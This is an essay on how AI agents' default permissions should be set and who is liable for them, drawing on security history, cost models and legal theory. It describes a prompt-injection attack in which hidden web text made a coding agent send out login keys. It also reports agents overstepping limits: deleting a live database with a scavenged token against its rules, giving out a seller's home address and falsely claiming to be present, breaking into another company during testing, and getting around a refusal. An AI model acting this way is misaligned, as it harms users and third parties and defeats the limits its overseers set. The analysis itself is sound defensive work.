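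Microsoft then extended security defaults to older customers, starting with those who had never changed their security settings. This protected people who had probably not thought about those settings, without overriding the choices of those who had. According to an undated Microsoft page, 94% of customers with free accounts keep the defaults on. One likely reason is that security defaults ask most people for a second proof of identity only when needed, such as on a new device. Microsoft has since made multi-factor login compulsory for Azure users.

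Attackers have also found ways around this protection. Datadog's 2024 report describes attackers using fake login pages to intercept sessions and persuading users to give malicious apps access to their mailboxes. These apps use OAuth, the same system that connects many agents to email. Once a user approves an app, it doesn't need their password or phone.

### Default passwords and the law

Microsoft and Amazon had commercial reasons to protect their customers. Makers of cheap internet-connected cameras and routers had less incentive, because the owner of a hacked camera often didn't notice and the attacks launched from it harmed other people.

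In 2016, malware called Mirai searched the internet for connected devices and tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords on them. At its peak, it controlled around 600,000 devices. That October, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made services including Twitter and Netflix unavailable to many people. Some owners couldn't have protected their devices because the manufacturer had built in a password that they had no practical way to change.

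A California law passed in 2018 and in effect since January 2020 requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the manufacturer can comply by giving each device a different password or making the user set up a new login before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

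The European standard EN 303 645, published in 2020, also rules out universal default passwords in consumer devices. The standard is voluntary, and laboratories can test products against it. Since 29 April 2024, the UK's product security regime has made three of its ideas compulsory. Manufacturers must avoid universal or easily guessed default passwords, tell people how to report security flaws, and state how long a product will receive security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a broader requirement that products have secure default settings.

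The password rules are clear, but there is little evidence of their effect. Neither California nor Britain has become known for large fines under its rules, and few compliance figures have been published. Later versions of Mirai also exploited software flaws, which unique passwords don't fix.

### CISA's secure-by-design campaign

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its US and foreign partners published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which CISA treats as the start of its secure-by-design campaign. The white paper asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about security problems, and put senior executives in charge of fixing them.

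Taking ownership means a company can't excuse a breach just by pointing to a setting that would have prevented it. The company should ship its product with important protections turned on, at no extra charge. Many manufacturers publish "hardening guides" that explain how to make a product safer. The white paper recommends replacing them with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of weakening a product that is already secure.

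In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge based on these ideas. CISA gave them a year to show measurable progress towards seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login and fewer default passwords. Each company could decide how to meet the goals and demonstrate its progress, and could start with only some of its products. According to an interview in The Record, officials would not remove companies from the pledge if they fell behind.

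CISA's Secure by Design campaign lost momentum when its leaders resigned in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 250 companies had signed the campaign's pledge by then, and called this the campaign's biggest accomplishment. TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* reported that CISA's acting director remained committed to the principles but said the approach would "evolve". Companies kept signing, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) counted 367 in June 2026, when the pledge was still voluntary.

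CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* links to companies' own progress reports. These can show that a company made a change, but they don't show whether its customers suffered fewer attacks than other companies' customers.

None of the pledge's seven goals limits what a product can access, so a company could meet them all and still ship an agent that can read the whole disk. CISA and five other agencies did address excessive access in their 2026 guidance on agents.

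### Which lessons apply to agents

A tester can check a password rule in minutes by setting up two new routers and seeing whether they accept the same factory password. An agent's access is harder to judge because the access it needs depends on the task. An agent needs to read last year's tax return to prepare this year's, but not to sort holiday photographs.

Some agent defaults are nearly as easy to check as a password, such as whether an agent can make a payment without approval. It is harder to judge whether the access a user later grants suits the task.

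| Earlier change | What agent makers could copy | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP firewall | Block access that few people need | People use agents because they can read files and take actions |
| Vista's prompts | Use prompts to make other companies request less access | This works only if users can see which connector caused each prompt |
| Office macros | Give material from strangers fewer privileges | A model mixes text from different sources, so it is harder to track where an instruction came from |
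| Cloud storage | Add a second safeguard where one mistake could expose data | An agent can also leak data through access that it needs |
| Multi-factor login | Protect existing users who never made a choice | Checking who logged in doesn't limit what an agent does afterwards |
| Default passwords | Ban defaults that are never appropriate | Most kinds of access are appropriate for some tasks |

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes also needs adjusting for agents. They expected users to notice if a system wrongly refused access, but an agent may respond to a refusal by finding another route, as Codex did with one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues. The user may then never learn that the setting was too strict or that the agent got around it. A fail-safe default for agents therefore has to cover every route to the same file or account, and the product should notify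 the user when it blocks something.

The effort needed to override a default matters too. Office used to offer a button that enabled macros when a user tried to open a document. The new default requires a separate procedure, which makes a hurried mistake less likely. ChatGPT's desktop app similarly requires two steps for full access, while Claude Code's one-click permission to read outside the working folder is closer to the old Office design. But a slow procedure suits only access that people rarely need. If programmers had to follow one several times an hour, many would probably look for a way to turn off the protection.

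Optional protections work less well than protective defaults, even when customers are technically skilled. Microsoft's Azure automatically creates long-lived access keys for its AI service. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using the service leave those keys available, while only 17% of organisations using Amazon's rival service, Bedrock, use its equivalent keys. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an Azure customer may have a key without using it, but an attacker who finds an unused key can still use it.

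## Choosing a default for each kind of access

Microsoft could turn the Windows firewall on for almost everyone because few people needed the connections it blocked. An agent needs more than one default because the same product may add calendar reminders, email strangers and delete databases. A sensible default for one of these actions could be too restrictive or too risky for another.

A vendor, employer or regulator can choose a default in four steps: list the actions, rate each one, look for dangerous combinations, then pick a setting.

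### List and rate the actions

The list should name actions rather than connectors. An email connector covers reading a message, drafting a reply, sending it, deleting a thread and setting up automatic forwarding, and some of these can do far more harm than others. The list should also include every action the agent's credentials allow, even if the product has no button for it. Files containing passwords or tokens need their own entry, because an agent that reads a password may be able to do whatever the password allows.

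For each action, assume that the agent gets it wrong, then ask:

- Can the user undo it, and would they notice in time?
- What is the largest plausible loss, including the total if the agent repeats the mistake?
- Could it harm third parties, such as customers or people named in the files?
- Might the agent be reading a stranger's text when it acts?

Third parties get a separate rating because they didn't choose the agent and can't change its settings.

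The companies involved partly determine the answer to the first question. A service that keeps deleted files for two days makes deletion reversible, which allows a looser default. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes this approach at Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

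Ratings can be too low when someone with more access than the agent acts on its output. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an agent that posted an answer on an internal Meta forum without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed user data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Most people would have rated posting on a staff forum as harmless.

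### Look for dangerous combinations

Some kinds of access can be much riskier together than apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

The channels through which an agent can send data out can be hard to recognise. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Instructions in tiny type on a web page posing as a technical guide led the agent to gather login keys and code from the user's project, then send them out by opening a malicious website in its browser. Visiting a web page therefore counts as external communication,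 even if the agent can't send email.

Willison's rule covers only theft. An agent can delete a folder or pay a fake invoice without leaking anything.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. In a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), mbgsec welcomes Meta's admission that prompt injection is unsolved, because some AI companies had recently suggested otherwise.

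Meta's own example, an email assistant, shows how demanding the rule is. The assistant reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. To comply, the vendor could let it read only messages from trusted senders, block its access to private messages, or require approval before it sends anything.

Each option makes the assistant less useful. Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule limits what agents can do, and that asking for approval shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails". Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how many uses Willison's combination rules out. Much ordinary office work involves both his examples of private data, such as invoices and customer records, and his examples of untrusted text, such as customers' emails and suppliers'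 documents.

The rule can also be too lenient. An agent with access to a sensitive system and the power to change it has only two of the properties, but it can destroy data by mistake, with no attacker involved. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label overstates the protection, since Meta's stated aim was only to prevent the worst results of prompt injection. The rule also counts properties only within one session, so an agent with a memory could save a stranger's instruction in one session and obey it in a later one.

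Both rules are good reasons to reject a set of permissions. Passing them isn't enough to approve one.

### Pick the least restrictive setting that works

Five settings cover most cases. "Off" suits access that few users of the product need, or access where one mistake could be ruinous. A sandbox suits frequent actions when a technical boundary can contain the damage. A cap on the total suits actions that each do little harm but add up. Asking each time suits rare actions that are hard to undo and depend on something only the user knows. Access with low ratings can be on by default.

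The table applies this to a general office assistant. A coding agent would need a different list.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Worst plausible result | Who else could suffer? | Strangers' text involved? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar reminder | Yes | A confusing reminder | Nobody | Sometimes | On |
| Edit files in one folder | Yes, with version history | Some lost work | Colleagues who share it | Sometimes | Sandboxed |
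| Visit web pages | No, if the visit leaks data | Stolen files | People named in them | Always | Sandboxed, with a list of permitted addresses |
| Move files to the recycle bin | Yes, for a while | A lost afternoon | Colleagues who share them | Sometimes | Capped at a few files per session |
| Read the inbox | No, once a message has leaked | Exposed secrets | Correspondents | Always | Off until the user connects it |
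| Send an email | Rarely | A leak or an unwanted promise | Recipients and people mentioned | Often | Ask each time |
| Buy goods | Sometimes | Repeated orders | Usually nobody | Often | Ask each time, with a monthly cap |
| Delete a live database | Only if the host allows it | Loss of the business | Its customers | Sometimes | Off |

Finally, the vendor should add up the prompts that these settings would produce on a normal day. If there are more than a handful, it should move the actions that cause the most prompts into a sandbox or under a cap to limit prompt fatigue.

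### What a strict default costs

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. They describe an office worker whose time is worth $60 an hour.

Suppose a strict default requires 20 approvals a day and each takes ten seconds. Over 230 working days, the worker spends almost 13 hours on approvals, which costs about $767. Open access requires no approvals but carries a 2% chance each year of a $20,000 loss. That risk costs $400 a year on average, so open access is cheaper.

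Some users will switch off the strict default. If 30% do, they avoid the $767 cost of prompts but take on the $400 risk, and the average cost falls to about $657. With a sandbox that removes 80% of the prompts, the average cost is about $153.

If each loss also costs outsiders $30,000, open access costs 2% of $50,000, or $1,000 a year. The strict default costs about $837, because 70% of users still lose time worth $767 and the other 30% each create an expected loss of $1,000.

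A vendor that considers only the downsides for its customers would prefer open access over constant prompts, while a regulator that also considers outsiders would prefer the prompts. They can disagree about this even if they accept the same facts, but both would choose the sandbox.

These results assume that approvals and the sandbox stop every loss, and that nobody disables the sandbox. The next table varies the assumptions. In each cell, the first figure counts only the user's costs and the second adds harm to outsiders.

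| Assumptions | Open access | Ask each time; 30% switch it off | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $400 / $1,000 | $657 / $837 | $153 / $153 |
| Yearly risk of 1% | $200 / $500 | $597 / $687 | $153 / $153 |
| Yearly risk of 5% | $1,000 / $2,500 | $837 / $1,287 | $153 / $153 |
| Five prompts a day, not 20 | $400 / $1,000 | $254 / $434 | $38 / $38 |
| Approvals stop only 60% of losses | $400 / $1,000 | $769 / $1,117 | $153 / $153 |
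| Sandbox stops half of losses; 30% disable it | $400 / $1,000 | $657 / $837 | $367 / $757 |

The choice between prompts and open access follows a simple rule. Prompts are cheaper when

*C* < *e* × *p* × *L*

where *C* is the yearly cost of answering them, *e* is the share of losses they stop, *p* is the yearly chance of a loss and *L* is its size. The share of users who switch the default off doesn't appear, because those users have the same costs under either default. It changes how much the strict default saves or wastes, but not which option is cheaper.

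If approvals stop every loss, prompts are worthwhile for users when the yearly risk exceeds 3.8%. The threshold falls to 1.5% when harm to outsiders is included. The vendor and the regulator disagree when the risk is between those figures, such as at 2%.

The regulator's preference also depends on whether people read the prompts. Participants in Yan's study who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of overreach. At that rate, the regulator would prefer open access even after counting losses to outsiders, because prompts would have to stop at least 77% of losses to be worthwhile.

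The sandbox has the smallest loss in every row, but the table leaves out the time spent setting it up and dealing with the tools it breaks. If that takes the worker more than about four hours a year, open access would leave her better off under the original assumptions. If losses to outsiders also count, the sandbox would be worth up to 14 hours of her time a year.

The losses are also uneven. The $400 average comes from one user in 50 losing $20,000 in a given year while the rest lose nothing. A small business that couldn't survive a $20,000 loss might reasonably choose the prompts anyway.

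### PocketOS loses its database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

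The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. One command, which Crane says took nine seconds, then deleted the live data and the backups stored with it.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

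Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the account, the widest access Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the easiest route through Railway's menus produced one with more access than the work required.

Railway's deletion default made the mistake much worse. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request through the API, which software uses to give Railway commands, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway already knew that this surprised customers. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee told a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the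 website.

Several defaults might have prevented the loss:

- An undo period for every deletion would have worked however the agent behaved. Railway added one within days, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that an "overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data with one request.
- A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have reached the live data. But a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its database, unless Railway also limited tokens by action, as Crane wants.
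- If Cursor had blocked internet access for commands unless the user approved it, someone would have seen the request first. Crane's post doesn't mention which approval mode was on, and a tired user might have approved it.

Crane also proposes making users type the volume's name before deleting it, but an agent could easily type the name itself. His other suggestion, confirmation by text message or email, would work better if the agent had no access to the user's texts or email.

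Written instructions did not stop the agent. Crane reports that the project's rules and Cursor's own instructions both told it not to run destructive commands unless asked. The agent's "confession" listed the rules it had broken.

Deletion through the API should have been off by default under the ratings, because it was permanent, could ruin the company and harmed its customers' customers. Neither rule about combinations would have applied, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent was reading a stranger's text.

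An agent built by the hosting company may not solve the problem. Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking that agent to analyse a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and its disk. The post is one customer's account and may describe an earlier version of the agent.

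### Muse gives out a home address

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let the AI agent Muse handle his listings. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge.

Constantin (2026) takes the timeline in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* from a screenshot of Muse's own summary. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. At 9:27, Muse told the buyer "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

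At first, nobody outside Meta could tell whether Muse had broken its permissions or acted within them. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, sensibly kept both explanations open. The answer matters because if Muse acted within its permissions, Meta may need to redesign them rather than fix a bug.

According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), the seller, Robb, had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta found "no breach of privacy controls".

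SiliconANGLE reports that Muse's second agent, the Sentinel, checks whether an existing policy authorises an action and asks the user only if it finds none. Once Robb had approved all Marketplace messages, that approval covered both an answer about the keyboard's condition and an invitation to his home.

Robb chose "Allow Always", but Meta decided what that setting included. The original default appears to have been protective, since he had to change it to stop the prompts. The danger came from how much more access the next setting gave. A vendor therefore has to rate every permission it offers, not just the default.

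A better design would have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard freely but made it ask Robb before giving out an address or agreeing to a meeting, as it already asks before purchases. Robb would have seen perhaps one extra prompt per sale. A minimum price could also have stopped Muse from accepting the low offer he complained about.

The agent had all three elements of Willison's combination: a private address, messages from a stranger and a way to reply. The buyer could get the address without an attack, just by asking where to collect the keyboard.

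Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer. That should help, but users will still have a poor choice if the permission it describes is too broad.

### A security test reaches the internet

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, had "inadvertently" given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in the other company. Meta had an interest in describing the breach as someone else's error.

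The test shows how a network default can harm outsiders, although it didn't involve a shipped product. According to Meta, Irregular had enabled internet access by mistake. Keeping the test machine offline unless someone deliberately connected it would probably have prevented the break-in. Adding a second block outside the machine, as Amazon did for its cloud storage, would have been safer still.

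In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Osmonbekov (2026) notes that two other AI companies had already disclosed unexpected behaviour by their agents. Meta compared its breach with theirs. After three such disclosures, relying on each tester to configure the network correctly looks like a poor plan.

Unlike in the cost example, the companies running the test benefited from whatever they learned, while an outside company suffered the break-in. Counting only harm to the user would have made internet access look almost harmless.

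### The case for permissive defaults

People use agents so they don't have to do tasks themselves. Robb wanted to avoid bargaining with buyers, and a prompt before every reply would have left him doing much of it himself. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher quoted by Sataua, calls agents "unprecedentedly useful" and compares using one to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. Both the risk and the usefulness of an agent depend on what access the person gives it.

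The cost example leaves this benefit out. If open access saved the same worker one more hour a week, the time saved would be worth $2,760 a year to her, which is more than the difference between any two defaults in the same row of the table. A vendor that measured only losses would choose a default that is too strict.

Expert users also have reasons to want fewer checks. A programmer who keeps good backups can recover from mistakes that would be permanent for someone without them, and an automated script can't answer a confirmation prompt. Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, partly because customers' scripts relied on requests running as soon as they arrived.

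Even an experienced programmer who fully understands a command may not know how much access a particular credential gives it. Crane, for example, ran a software company but didn't know what his token could do.

A strict default can also leave people less safe if it leads them to turn off every check, as some Claude Code users did. Suppose a strict default stops every loss for users who keep it, but 30% of users switch it off. If all users face the same risk, 30% of the losses still happen. A looser default that everyone keeps and that stops 80% of losses would let through only 20%.

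Meta's executives make a similar argument for Muse, saying that people approve constant requests by reflex and that permissions can instead be limited by task, service, transaction or time (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). These limits are a reasonable alternative only if they match what users think they are agreeing to. Robb's permission, for example, was limited to one service but still covered his home address.

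The argument for permissive defaults is strongest when mistakes are reversible and harm the user who benefits. It is much weaker when they harm someone else. A programmer can choose to risk an afternoon of her own work, but she can't decide for another company that it should risk a break-in.

Better recovery can sometimes satisfy both sides. Railway's customers can still delete a volume from a script without a confirmation prompt, but they now have 48 hours to undo the deletion.

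## Deciding who sets each default and who answers for it

At least four companies could have made the loss of PocketOS's database less likely, and each could blame the others. If no company is responsible for an agent's starting permissions, each can assume that another has made them safe.

The platform provider is the obvious candidate, for three reasons:

1. Most users keep the settings that came with the product.
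2. The provider can change a setting for all of them at once, which costs far less than having each user change it.
3. The provider hears about failures from many customers, while each customer sees only its own.

Supporters conclude that the platform provider should ship a protective default, and should compensate people or pay a fine if a careless choice of default causes harm. But someone could accept all three reasons and still think users should look after themselves, so the argument also requires a principle for deciding who should bear the losses from an accident.

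### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed such a principle in a 1970 book on accident law. Under it, the cost of an accident should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* describes a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. Suppose the fires destroy £3,000 of crops a year. The railway could prevent them with a spark guard costing £1,000 a year, or the farmer could plant clover, which burns less easily, and earn £400 less. The farmer is the least-cost avoider. If she bears the cost of the fires, she will plant clover. If the railway bears it, the railway will fit the guard, which costs £600 more than switching to clover, unless it pays her to plant clover instead.

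The economist Ronald Coase argued that bargains like this can produce the cheapest solution no matter who is liable. A railway can negotiate with one farmer, but a million users can't each negotiate with an agent's maker about file access. Someone whose address leaks from another person's computer can't negotiate at all. So the liability rule matters much more for agents than for the farmer and the railway.

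Suppose a million people use an agent that can read every file on their computers, and narrowing that access would take $500,000 of engineering work. Leaving users to narrow it themselves would cost them $10 million in total if each spent ten minutes finding the setting and their time was worth $60 an hour, though many would never look for it.

Besides requiring engineering work, the new default could take up users' time. If each user spent an extra half hour a year on approvals, the lost time would be worth $30 million annually. The default would then have to prevent about 1,500 losses of $20,000 each year to be worthwhile. The provider could still make the change more cheaply than anyone else, but it might reasonably decide not to.

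American courts make a similar comparison under the Learned Hand test, by which a company is negligent only if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) explains the test and says he thinks the company that develops an agent is generally the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it chooses the design and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices.

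Some lawyers would make companies pay even when they were careful. In *Escola*, a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes no-fault liability for physical injuries caused by AI. He argues that consumers have little reason to avoid risky AI products, partly because their health insurers don't charge them more for using one. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for companies that develop large AI models. The argument for protective defaults needs only negligence, since it holds the provider responsible only for careless choices.

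### How well the three reasons hold up

Evidence on pensions and software defaults strongly supports the claim that people keep the settings they start with. But many Claude Code users turned off their permission prompts, and Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" in Muse. A provider should therefore also answer for the settings people are likely to switch to. The claim that people keep their starting settings is also weaker for large employers, whose administrators are supposed to review a product's settings before staff use it.

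The provider knows less than the argument suggests. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, compiled by the security firm Manifold. Security controls detected only 11 of them, and the median incident took 70 days to discover. A provider that waits for complaints may therefore learn about a dangerous default months too late. Still, the provider can collect reports and find a pattern more easily than any one customer can.

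Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that holding the cheapest cost avoider liable often picks the wrong person. The doctor or driver closest to an accident may look like the cheapest avoider but have no control over how the AI system works. An office worker who approves an agent's request is in a similar position. Segal would place liability on the party best able to observe and manage the risk across the whole system.

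Under that test, the platform provider has more control than the office worker, but the model developer may have even more. Two of Segal's signs of control are power over the training data and over the model's design, and a platform provider that rents its model has neither.

### Other parties that can prevent harm

**Deployers know the task and the data.** A platform provider doesn't know which of a hospital's folders contain patient records, or which of a law firm's clients are in a dispute. Herbosch argues that a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate should share responsibility for relying on it, and that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make informed decisions. But somebody has to choose the starting permissions before the deployer begins using the product. The deployer's knowledge is a reason for the provider to build precise controls that the deployer can adjust.

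**Model developers influence how easily text can mislead an agent.** A platform provider can't retrain a model it rents, but it can add a sandbox, test each model before release, and choose a different one. It also knows that prompt injection sometimes succeeds against every model, so it shouldn't ship a default that is safe only if the model never makes a mistake.

**Connected services can refuse or limit an action.** Banks can block agents, and Railway's undo period now protects customers whichever agent they use. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding these services responsible for negligent login security and for arbitrarily excluding agents that meet an agreed standard. It would hold agent providers responsible for actions outside the user's permission, and users responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning. A connected service is a useful second safeguard, but it usually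 can't tell what the user asked the agent to do.

**Open-source projects may have no company behind them.** The popular open-source agent OpenClaw launched without safety or security guardrails, according to *Designing Loyalty*, a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026). Chinese authorities responded by restricting its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies.

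The online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for what it does, including a private individual running one at home. This rule works for a company that builds a product on open-source software, because the company chooses what to install and can change the defaults. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, hosts it in the cloud and harms another company. The business that built the agent should usually be the first to pay.

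The proposal works badly for a hobbyist, who may not understand the risks or have enough money to compensate anyone. Suing volunteers wouldn't help much either. A protective default is especially valuable in a volunteer project because there may be no one to pay for the damage.

### When two parties should both take care

People can misapply the least-cost principle by looking for only one responsible party. In an example with invented figures, a leak would cost $100,000. The platform provider could spend $500 a year per customer on a sandbox, and the deployer could spend $600 on limiting the agent's access to the files each task needs.

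| Who takes precautions | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Platform provider only | 2% | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Deployer only | 2.5% | $2,500 | $600 | $3,100 |
| Both | 0.5% | $500 | $1,100 | $1,600 |

The provider's precaution is cheaper and more effective, but the total cost is lowest if both take precautions. If the provider had to pay for every leak, the deployer could save $600 by doing nothing, and the total cost would rise to $2,500. If the deployer had to pay for every leak, the provider would have no reason to build the sandbox.

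A better rule would make each party pay for leaks that result from its own carelessness. If the provider built the sandbox but the deployer did nothing, the deployer would face an expected loss of $2,000. Taking care would cost it at most $1,100, with $600 going to precautions and up to $500 to the remaining expected losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law in the same way. If several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't have to pay for it will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

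The platform provider should therefore choose the original default, but other companies shouldn't escape responsibility for what only they can control.

### What governments, industry and researchers propose

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, comes closest to dividing the work. It names the main audience for each stage of an agent's life. Its "vendors" are roughly platform providers, and its "operators" are roughly deployers.

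| Stage | Main audience | Advice that affects access |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give agents the minimum permissions for approved tasks; build in points for human approval |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Limit the damage from unexpected behaviour; turn on logging by default; stop agents from changing their own privileges |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with limited access and expand it gradually |
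| Operation | Vendors and operators | Keep privileges to what the task needs; require approval for high-impact actions |

The guidance also has a passage headed "Secure by default", but it says very little about initial access. It recommends that an agent stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain, that the system handle errors well, and that it keep partly working if something breaks. All three concern what happens when something goes wrong, so a vendor could follow them and still let the agent read the whole disk from the start.

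Other passages make clear that the agencies wouldn't want that, but they address much of their advice to vendors and operators together. A vendor could leave access open and expect the operator to narrow it, while the operator assumed the vendor already had. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but don't recommend who should have it.

Industry prefers the phrase "shared responsibility". In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by leading AI developers, divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent), outside services and users. Developers are supposed to anticipate how people will use their models and defend against prompt injection. Deployers can add sandboxes and monitoring, and apply least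 privilege.

The forum's list describes suppliers of harnesses but gives them no particular duty, which is strange because the harness controls which tools an agent can use and is a natural place to check its actions. The list also emphasises that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions "a user has granted". That wording fits Robb's choice in Muse, but a default is a permission the user may never have considered. The brief does note that some approval prompts may create only an illusion of oversight. Its advice that guidance should match what each party controls is sensible, and for defaults it would give the first duty to whoever ships them.

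Genasci Smith and colleagues want a stronger obligation. They propose that developers and deployers owe users a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, starting in sectors such as health and finance. By "deployer" they mean the company that turns a model into an agent for users, which in consumer products is usually the platform provider. The duty would require these companies to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
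- avoid steering users towards their own products against the users' interests
- use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Courts probably wouldn't create this duty on their own, so the brief calls for legislation. It also recommends a privacy law allowing an agent to access only what the user's instruction requires. That law would affect default permissions more directly.

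A duty of loyalty would work well against a shopping agent that chose a more expensive hotel because its maker earned a commission. It is less useful against carelessness, because a provider that exposes every file by mistake and gains nothing may still have been loyal. Because the duty protects the user, it also might not help a client whose records leak from an accountant's computer. The brief explains why disclosure often fails, but two of its four obligations rely on consent, which people may give just as carelessly.

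The brief also traces some defaults to the standards that connect agents to tools. Anthropic released one widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol, without built-in authorisation. Later versions added it but left it optional. Some developers will omit optional protections, so the people who write these standards also influence what agents can reach.

Researchers disagree about whether model developers face enough legal pressure. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Herbosch is more optimistic that courts can adapt existing rules on negligence and defective products, although he would make developers strictly liable for some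 harm from poor training data. These positions are all compatible with making the platform provider responsible for defaults, but they differ over how much responsibility the model developer should keep when the default was reasonable and the model still failed.

### How contracts move the risk to customers

Vendors have already divided responsibility in their terms of service, mostly in their own favour. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT "solely responsible", as between the builder and OpenAI, for the actions and configurations they use or enable. The terms changed on 30 September 2026 to cover users of Dots, OpenAI's autonomous agents. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such changes, reports in *OpenAI Service Terms* that these users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor the agents, and that they are liable for transactions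 the agents make for them.

OpenAI's *Education Terms* add that the company isn't responsible for outside services that its products use. If a loss involves a connector, the user could be left trying to recover it from two companies that each blame the other.

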